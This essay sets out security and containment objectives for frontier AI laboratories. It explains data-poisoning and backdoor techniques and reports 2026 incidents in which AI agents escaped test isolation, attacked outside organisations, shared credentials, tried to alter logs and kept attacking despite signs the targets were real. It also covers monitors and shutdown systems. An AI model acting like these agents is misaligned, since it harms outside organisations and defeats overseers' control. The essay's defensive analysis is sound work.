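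The objective on background checks covers people "attempting to gain work-related access", which on a natural reading means applicants, and the Code does not require the laboratory to repeat the check. The objective would not cover an employee who runs into debt after five years and accepts a bribe. Appendix 4.5 partly fills this gap with "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the Code does not define. It could mean offering employees a fake bribe to see whether they report it, or just a yearly questionnaire. The default measures do not include dual authorisation, so a laboratory could adopt all of them and still let one trusted engineer copy the weights.

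### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and came to suspect Bruce Ivins, the vaccine researcher who looked after it. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

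If the FBI was right, the attacker was a respected employee of more than 20 years who already had all the access he needed. A background check on new applicants in 2001 would not have covered him. Investigators pointed to the long evenings he spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were sent, which a rule requiring two people to be present would have prevented. An expert panel that later reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that they contained grounds to refuse him a clearance, and that nobody had followed up on those grounds.

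American laboratories need federal approval for each person who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI checks government databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the highest-risk of these pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, have also had to assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. Staff must be able to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

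This system sensibly has the government search records that an employer cannot see, while the employer watches for changes in behaviour that no database contains. The SL5 draft includes similar monitoring by the employer and rescreens people more often, but it could not give laboratories the government's record searches. Under the pathogen rules, however, each laboratory largely decides what counts as suitable, so a weak assessment can satisfy them.

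### Privacy, employment law and recruitment

Thorough vetting means asking employees, most of whom have done nothing wrong, about their debts, friends, travel and health, and then monitoring them for as long as they stay. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service, and its checks catch both spies but also flag 5 per cent of everyone else. The checks will then flag about 100 innocent people along with the two spies. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, a temporary limit on access and a chance for the employee to answer, rather than immediate dismissal.

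The law also limits what an employer can do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California statute that applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. These rights are reasonable for a job applicant, but they would make a laboratory that suspects someone of spying tell that person what it knows. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, which Thiergart and colleagues list, along with Illinois, as a place where even the monitoring they propose may not be feasible.

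The larger drawback is the harm to recruitment. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A vetting scheme that treated all of them as suspects would drive some to competitors, including Chinese ones. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals to access two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to shut out its own foreign employees for over two weeks.

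Just Security recommends matching each person's background check to their access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about continuing ties to certain governments. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation. US arms-export rules already take a similar approach to foreign employees in some cases, based on a person's contacts and conduct rather than nationality alone.

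This answers much of the objection, because dozens of people would face intrusive checks instead of thousands. It works only if the laboratory has already reduced the number of people who can access the weights. It works less well for research secrets, because much of the staff knows some of them and would need the same checks.

### Can a private employer vet well enough?

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5. According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment. Such checks are unlikely to reveal a secret meeting with an intelligence officer or a debt that makes someone easy to blackmail. Government investigators can search intelligence files, and lying to them can be a crime.

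Gekker and colleagues cite two kinds of case to argue for government help. In the first, North Korean workers have obtained remote IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Better identity checks would stop many of them, and a company can do these itself, for instance by requiring new employees to meet in person. In the second, a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Prosecutors said he joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022. Even a perfect background check at hiring might have found nothing, so his case is better evidence for continuous monitoring.

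If the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax case shows that government vetting can fail too. The government's help would still be valuable against the attacker SL5 is meant to address, a state that can spend years preparing a candidate with a clean record. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the agencies keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. This would resemble the FBI's role in vetting people for work with pathogens. Rejected employees would be unable to see the evidence, so the scheme would need some route of appeal.

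Until that help arrives, a laboratory aiming for SL5 should assume that one of its custodians may be a spy. Thiergart and colleagues give this as a reason for dual authorisation, which limits what a spy missed by vetting can do alone.

### Suppliers

A laboratory can protect its hardware supply by testing components, tracing where they came from and avoiding reliance on any one maker. The SL5 draft uses all three methods, mostly by applying NIST's existing supply chain guidance.

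The laboratory writes its security requirements for chips into the contract while the chips are still being designed, because nobody can add a hardware feature after manufacture. When the chips arrive, it tests a sample to check that the host computer cannot read the protected memory, that each chip can prove its identity and that it rejects unsigned software. The laboratory also inspects critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering, using methods such as X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

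Inspecting a sample of chips is a good way to find a design flaw, which every chip shares, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. Suppose a spy has tampered with ten accelerators in a shipment of 10,000. If the laboratory inspects 100 at random, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of picking any of the altered ones. It would have to inspect about 2,600 to raise the chance to 95 per cent, and it would still have to recognise the tampering.

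Provenance, the record of where something came from and who has handled it, can narrow the search. The draft requires an inventory of suppliers, graded by how critical their products are, and contracts that pass the security requirements down to subcontractors. Suppliers must also screen the people who develop critical components. A provenance record can show that a batch of chips spent two weeks in an unknown warehouse, but not that the chips were altered inside the factory if the factory's records are false.

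Supplier diversity can improve security or weaken it, depending on whether an attacker must compromise both suppliers or only one. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of having been compromised, an attacker who must defeat both suppliers' encryption devices on the same line succeeds with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if the laboratory buys servers from both and either supplier's servers can read the weights, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 9.75 per cent. The second arrangement protects availability, since one supplier can replace the other, but weakens confidentiality. There may be little choice of suppliers for AI accelerators, and the draft's diversity objective applies only where feasible.

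The objective for suppliers could be that no single supplier's compromised product can release the weights or alter a model unnoticed. No laboratory could claim this today for its accelerators, because they hold the weights unencrypted while they compute. The objective would still show where the laboratory depends on one company's honesty. The EU Code has no objective for hardware or software suppliers.

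### Tampering without theft

An attacker can alter a model without stealing anything. If a coding model is compromised this way, a bank that asks it for software may get a program with a deliberate weakness, and so may every other customer. The encryption and the registry of copies can both be working as intended when this happens. The bandwidth cap doesn't block the attack because it limits outgoing data, and the harmful data came in.

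Banerjee and Aarne argue that security work for AI has concentrated on theft and service failures, and that nobody has produced an integrity equivalent of RAND's security levels. Nevo's proposal for a national programme does list malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft. The EU Code has one objective on model sabotage, but it aims only to reduce the risk, and its default measure is to check training data "for indications of tampering".

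Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is comparatively easy to find, because the model does worse on ordinary tests. Subversion can take three forms:

- A systematic bias, such as favouring one government's account of events, appears in many answers, so testers can find it by asking enough questions on the subject.
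- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain cue. A model might write sound code for everyone except one government department. Testers who do not know the cue may never see the behaviour.
- A secret loyalty has no fixed cue. The model works for the attacker's interests wherever it sees a chance, and hides this from its testers.

Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, but they think current models lack the awareness and independence to act on one. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that models now have more of the necessary skill than that assessment implies, although it is not evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty in a model. Backdoors are already feasible.

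### The evidence on data poisoning

Poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. Anyone can try to poison the public web pages and code that a model learns from in pre-training, the first and largest stage, but the attacker cannot be sure the material will pass the laboratory's filters or have the intended effect. Later stages use smaller sets of mostly private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access. However, an insider can study the filters and prepare data to pass them.

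A 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, has done the most to change expectations about data poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne discuss it. The team trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and added malicious documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Growing datasets would make poisoning harder each year if an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training data, but they don't give that protection when a fixed number of documents is enough.

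The backdoor in this experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. The models were also far smaller than those at the frontier. The result therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a few hundred documents could corrupt a frontier model. Further support comes from a study of 24 models, also cited by Banerjee and Aarne, in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

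Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, the attacker must plant 25,000 when the filter catches 99 per cent of them, and 250,000 when it catches 99.9 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a model with five trillion weights. This assumes that the filter never discards good data. If it wrongly removed 1 per cent of that model's 100 trillion tokens, the laboratory would lose a trillion tokens of useful text.

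The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught, and newer attacks make this doubtful. In a 2026 attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the defenders had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. Other researchers produced backdoors in which the model learned both the cue and the harmful behaviour by generalising from other examples. Neither appeared in the training data, so a person who read every line would find nothing to remove.

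Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can also pass on unwanted traits. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model acquired a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs were unrelated to the trait. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, which is common in a laboratory that trains new models on the output of its old ones.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it how to bypass its own safeguards. This shows that one person without inside access can influence a widely used model. But planting a lasting loyalty to a foreign state goes far beyond getting past a model's refusals.

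### Objectives for data and code

Poisoning is hard to spot by inspection, which leads to one objective: *for every model in use, the laboratory can show from signed records which data, code and earlier checkpoints went into it, and that the model now running is the one it approved.* The laboratory could meet this objective in five steps.

1. It stores each dataset where nobody can overwrite it and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
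2. It records the source and date of outside data, and which model wrote any synthetic data.
3. It logs every filter and change it applies to the data.
4. It signs each checkpoint cryptographically, together with the records of how it was made.
5. Once the model is in use, it regularly compares the hash of the running weights with the approved one.

The last step catches a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the real model with it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more worrying than crude damage to the weights, which shows up as a sudden loss of performance. Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Keeping a copy from each step would be very expensive. For a model with one terabyte of weights and 100,000 training steps, the weights alone would take up 100,000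 terabytes. An alternative would be training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, but these need more research.

A signed record of training data is useful when somebody discovers a harmful source and the laboratory needs to know within hours which of its models learned from it. The signature does not show that the data is safe, because data that was poisoned before signing still carries a valid signature.

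A second objective requires dual authorisation for changes: *no one person can alter the training data, training code, data filters or released weights of a model without review by someone else who understands the change.* This guards against an insider who edits the private data used in later training stages, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect laboratories check less carefully than public data. The objective covers data filters because an attacker who weakens a filter can poison every model that depends on it. An AI agent working for an engineer should count as the same person as the engineer. Otherwise, one employee could have one agent write a change and another approve it.

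An auditor can test this objective by asking an employee to try to make a harmless change alone. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filters separately by planting known malicious examples that a working filter should catch. This can reveal a faulty filter, but a pass shows only that the filter still catches familiar attacks.

The third objective is *to keep all outside data isolated until it has passed screening.* The SL5 draft requires laboratories to receive this data in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Software then screens text, code, images, audio and any other input a model might read. Data that fails stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The laboratory records which version of the screening software examined each item, so that it can rescreen old data when better software appears.

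### What an unattainable objective is worth

The staging area is only as effective as its screening, and Thiergart and colleagues describe the detection of harmful content as an open research problem. They call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The draft requires laboratories to invest in research, but a breakthrough is not assured.

In the meantime, a laboratory can conform to the draft and still let poisoned data through. Each organisation sets its own detection thresholds, and the detailed rule on human review covers only data that the software has flagged or could not process. Poisoned data that the software does not recognise would pass through the staging area without anyone looking at it, and an auditor would still find that the laboratory had followed every step.

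If every laboratory fails such an objective, including it does not help a board or regulator tell which laboratories are careful. Auditors may also get used to excusing that failure and then excuse others. But leaving the objective out would not remove the danger, and a laboratory that passed all the others might conclude that its models were free of hidden behaviour.

It is better to separate the objectives laboratories can meet now from those they cannot. Laboratories can already ensure that no outside data bypasses the staging area and that they can find everything they let in. Testers can check this by trying to smuggle in a harmless file. Laboratories cannot yet ensure that no planted behaviour reaches a finished model. That objective should stay in the set, marked "not met", with the name of the executive who accepted the risk and a date for reconsidering it.

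That status should affect how the laboratory uses its models. For example, if it cannot rule out a backdoor in a coding model, it should not let that model be the only reviewer of its security software. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work, since an attacker would then have to compromise more than one. A laboratory could do the same, but it would have to show a competitor its most sensitive code unless it could run the competitor's model on its own machines.

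## Objectives for containing a laboratory's own AI agents

A model can misuse its access even if nobody has tampered with it. The risk is greatest with AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. Containment means keeping an agent's actions within the systems and permissions the laboratory has given it. Unlike objectives against theft, which keep attackers out, containment objectives protect the outside world from the laboratory's own systems.

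This reversal changes what counts as failure, because a laboratory could meet every objective for protecting its weights while its agents attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three other organisations, but no model copied itself out.

Unlike a thief, who has to get into the laboratory, an agent starts inside it with working credentials. Laboratories also instruct some agents to hack, because they measure how well a new model can attack computers before deciding what safeguards it needs. They switch off the usual safeguards for these tests, so the test environment may be the only barrier left. They also repeat the tests thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour may occur.

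### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The news led Anthropic to search its records, where it found its three incidents. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account. The Insider's Russian article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot.

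| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Dozens of Hugging Face's servers, its production credentials and four private code repositories; a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers | Real systems at three organisations, including several hundred rows of live data at one | An outside chatbot |
| Time to notice | 11 days from internet access to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | No figure reported |
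| Who was harmed | Hugging Face; a customer of the cloud company Modal; the holder of an account at an unnamed organisation | The three organisations; owners of other computers that ran harmful software a model had published | No victim reported |
| Objective absent or unmet | No unapproved internet access; timely detection | Verified isolation before each run | No unapproved internet access |

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

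Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR and Redwood Research later reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings and the response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

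Anthropic's incidents involved test environments from an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

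There may have been many more incidents. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Keeping agents off the internet

All three cases involved internet access that nobody had approved. The most basic containment objective is therefore that *no agent reaches the live internet during training or testing unless a named person has approved that access for that run.*

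OpenAI has rebuilt its training systems around this idea. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it cannot rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

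Isolation also weakens once a model is useful. When OpenAI's employees start working with a new model, they may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

Agents can also misuse access that a laboratory has approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took a series of unauthorised actions. A laboratory should therefore list the sites and actions each approval covers, and grant approval only if it can reliably halt a run that goes beyond them.

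The next objective is that *someone verifies the isolation of the test environment before each run.* Since August, Anthropic has asked this of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it follows the same rule itself. The check has to be frequent because engineers keep changing the systems around the test. An auditor can ask for the result for any run, and can secretly open a harmless connection to see whether the next check finds it.

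Verification would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it might not have prevented OpenAI's in July, which involved previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic therefore also asks its partners to have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, before the real test begins.

Another of Anthropic's rules is to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A laboratory that removes impossible tasks, or rewards agents for reporting them, gives its agents less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

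### Permissions and records

Least privilege is the security rule that a person or program gets only the access it needs. For agents, the objective could be that *an agent that takes full control of its own environment can still reach only what its current task requires.* A tester can check this by taking the agent's place and listing everything within reach.

This objective must cover contact between agents. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, so one agent's success became available to many others. Agents on separate tasks need compartments, as researchers do, unless the laboratory intends them to cooperate.

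A separate objective should cover records: *the laboratory keeps a complete record of what every agent did, which no agent can alter, and reviews all of it.* Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from its evaluations, and some incidents went unnoticed for months. Because it had kept the transcripts, it found these incidents within a day of starting to look.

A small sample can easily miss rare harmful runs. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, and a random 1 per cent sample would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Software can read every transcript, but a person still has to judge what it flags.

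Records should also be hard to tamper with. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their own logs, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. A recital in the European Commission's code warns that companies may lose or overwrite information about a serious incident before they know it has happened.

### Detecting and stopping

The time limit in a detection objective needs a clear starting point. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access. Three days later, they extracted their first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems, and within 26 minutes they had shared working credentials with other agents. An alarm at the first event would have given OpenAI three days to act, while an alarm at the second would have given it less than half an hour. The objective should therefore be that *security staff learn within minutes that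 an agent has crossed its boundary, whether or not it has done any harm.*

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's August monitoring, in which one model reads another's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had such monitors at the time of the incident but didn't run them on the tests involved. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

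An alarm also has to lead to action. The staff on call on 27 June had correctly identified the cause of their alarm. Anthropic reports a related problem in which its reviewers sometimes left faulty training tasks in use because they dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff who confirmed that an agent was attacking internal systems would have to stop it.

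Even 30 minutes may be too long, since the agents in July extracted and shared credentials in less time than that. By November, OpenAI had monitoring that automatically stops work if a model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic's new software blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stops will interrupt some harmless work, but those interruptions are much easier to repair than an intrusion.

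Stopping all of a laboratory's agents is harder than stopping one, and the laboratory cannot be sure it has done so unless it can list its running models. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but its agents were still gaining new access to its systems more than four hours later. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every use of the model family involved. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

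This suggests the objective that *the laboratory can stop every running copy of any model within a set time, and regularly rehearses doing so.* In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room for this purpose. The Insider describes how it works:

1. Each research task gets its own identifier.
2. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
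3. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room refuses.
4. If Control Room itself fails, the software blocks all requests until the service recovers.

According to OpenAI, output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop. An agent that produces 50 tokens per second can write up to 1,750 more in that time, enough for several commands. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay, which exists because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of requesting a new one at every step.

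Blocking everything when Control Room fails is the safer choice, but one faulty service can then halt the company's research. The rule already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system. Control Room cannot stop a copy on somebody else's computers, so it works only if the laboratory also prevents the theft of its weights.

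A rehearsal could use harmless agents spread across the laboratory's systems. The laboratory would fail if any of the agents were still active after the time limit, or if the staff on duty didn't know who had the authority to stop them.

### Telling those affected

Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Without that notice, they would not have known to change their passwords or check for further damage. The objective is that *anyone whose systems an agent may have entered hears from the laboratory within a set time, with enough detail to repair the damage.*

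On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic identified its incidents on Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July, but had not reached one of the organisations by 30 July. An attacker can do a lot with stolen credentials in three days. A 24-hour limit for notifying affected organisations would be reasonable, with a first notice that contains only what the laboratory knows so far.

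A deadline for reporting incidents is of little use without a deadline for detecting them. If the reporting period starts when the laboratory discovers an incident, a laboratory that takes three months to detect an attack can still meet a 24-hour reporting deadline.

### Are ordinary security measures enough?

Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions of the SL5 standard to deal with AI insiders more directly, but their first draft relies on defences designed for state attackers. The argument that ordinary security mostly suffices has three parts:

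- The techniques were familiar. Anthropic's models exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and OpenAI admits that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".
- The remedies are familiar too. Isolation, least privilege and strong authentication are in every serious security standard. The SL5 air gap would have made Hugging Face much harder for the agents to reach.
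- A separate set of objectives costs time. Security staff would have to maintain and test two lists that often call for the same firewall.

These points are good reasons to reuse existing controls, but they don't show that existing objectives are complete. The SL5 draft doesn't include Hugging Face's servers among the assets it protects. The EU Code counts AI models as possible insiders, but its objective for them covers only models that copy themselves out. None of Anthropic's three incidents would have breached that objective.

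Staff following ordinary security procedures can also fail to recognise the problem. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw activity that would have looked like an attack coming from a stranger, but they knew it came from a test of hacking skills. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident. An objective that specifies when to stop an agent makes that mistake less likely.

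The better reason for separate objectives is that some causes of agent misbehaviour lie in training, which network security does not affect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations that involved no real systems, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. Cheating is probably not the only cause of such behaviour, but a laboratory could follow every firewall rule and still leave its training tasks unrepaired. When Anthropic checked its own tasks in the spring, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

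Anthropic's view has changed in this direction. In July, it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend). By the end of August, it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

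Better behaviour cannot replace containment either. OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its public products can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. If one run in 100 would otherwise lead to an attack, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in 10,000. At that rate, a laboratory that ran as many tests as Anthropic reviewed would still expect about 14 attacks.

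Laboratories should therefore write separate containment objectives but meet them with shared controls wherever possible. For example, a firewall that blocks thieves can also contain agents if someone tests it in both directions. The SL5 draft could add most of these objectives without changing its requirements for buildings or hardware. It would need new measures mainly for contact between agents, the quality of training tasks, and stopping every copy of a model at once.

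## How to show that an objective is met

A laboratory must show its board, customers and regulators that it meets the objectives it has chosen. The easiest evidence to offer, that it knows of no theft of its weights, is weak because such a theft can easily go unnoticed.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a laboratory's weights are secure if the laboratory would probably miss a theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves steal the weights of 300 out of 1,000 similar laboratories in a year, and each victim has a 20 per cent chance of noticing. The 700 laboratories that lost nothing and 240 of the victims would all report no known theft. A laboratory in that group would still have a 26 per cent chance of having lost its weights, compared with 30 per cent across all 1,000. If victims noticed 90 per cent of thefts, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. A clean record is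 therefore strong evidence only if the laboratory can show separately that it would notice a theft, for instance by having testers steal dummy files.

### Three claims about a control

A laboratory can claim, for example, that it has a rule requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, that staff follow the rule, or that the rule would stop the attacker named in the objective. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

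| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Policies, system settings and interviews on a given date | Staff ignore the rule when they are busy |
| The control operates | Records from several months, from which an auditor takes a sample | The control works as designed, but the design is too weak |
| The control would stop the named attacker | An exercise in which testers with similar resources try to defeat it, and analysis of the attacks they cannot try | The attacker finds a route that the testers missed |

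Company statements usually support only the claim that a control exists. For example, OpenAI (2025) reported that it runs internal and external penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. A reader cannot tell from this statement who did the testing, what access they had or whether they got in.

### Audits over a period

The best-known evidence that controls operate is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

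To check the two-person rule, a Type II auditor would get a list of every copy made of the weights during the audit period and check a sample for two approvals each. Suppose staff made 500 copies and skipped the second approval for ten of them. An auditor who samples 25 has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no violations. That chance of missing them may be acceptable for expense claims, but one unapproved copy of the weights could be the one that a thief takes. Software can check all 500 records, so a laboratory has little reason to rely on a sample.

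SOC 2 also lets a company choose its own controls, and its criteria do not specify which attacker those controls must stop. A laboratory could therefore get a clean report for defences that would stop an amateur but not a criminal group. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accountants' institute now offers SOC 2 together with the AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting is useful because agents change quickly, but the tests still need to be based on a stated attacker.

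### Attack exercises

An exercise is evidence about a particular grade of attacker only if the testers have comparable people, time, money, tools and starting access. RAND's OC3 criminal group consists of ten experienced professionals working for several months. If that means four months, the group can put in 40 person-months of work, whereas three consultants who test for two weeks put in about 1.5. If the consultants fail to reach the weights, that is little evidence that the criminal group would fail.

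Organisers can save time by giving the testers something the attacker would probably get anyway, such as one employee's account and laptop. The exercise then shows what a thief could do with them, but not how hard they are to steal. Testers should also record when security staff noticed them, so that the exercise covers detection as well as prevention.

Even skilled testers can mistake a serious flaw for a harmless one if they stop too early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

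A run of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that works one time in five will still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Testers cannot reproduce an attack by the most capable states, but they can start from a position that one of those states might reach, such as control of every server in a weight enclave, and check whether the next barrier holds. If a bandwidth cap still works under those conditions, that is good evidence that the objective is met.

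When the attacker is an AI agent, the laboratory can test its controls with one, as OpenAI does when it has its strongest models attack its training environments. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, found that models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for employees of AI laboratories. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

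Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour at times the model cannot predict. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help to anticipate new problems. A laboratory needs both random samples, which show how agents behave in ordinary work, and exercises that show what agents can do if they try.

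### Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code

Appendix 4.5 of the European Commission's code requires companies to obtain assurance that their defences meet the Security Goal, in which they describe the attackers they are defending against. The appendix sets seven objectives for this assurance.

| Objective | Default measure |
|---|---|
| Independent validation that defences work, if the company's own expertise is inadequate | Regular external security reviews |
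| Validation of network and physical access controls, and discovery of gaps | Frequent red-teaming (attack exercises) |
| Validation of the integrity of network software | Bug bounties for systems that the public can reach |
| Validation of defences against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff |
| Easier reporting of security problems | Secure channels for outsiders |
| Detection of suspicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |
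| Timely and effective response | A security team that watches for alerts and handles breaches |

The appendix's most useful feature is its requirement that the assurance relate to the Security Goal. A company that names a criminal syndicate as its attacker therefore cannot rely on a red team with an amateur's skills. However, the appendix does not set a minimum frequency or strength for the exercises, and the external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

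The condition on external reviews is a larger weakness, because the company judges its own expertise. The same code is stricter about tests of what a model can do. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators for these tests unless the model is no riskier than an existing safe one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. There is no good reason to trust a company's judgement more on whether thieves can steal its model than on whether the model is dangerous.

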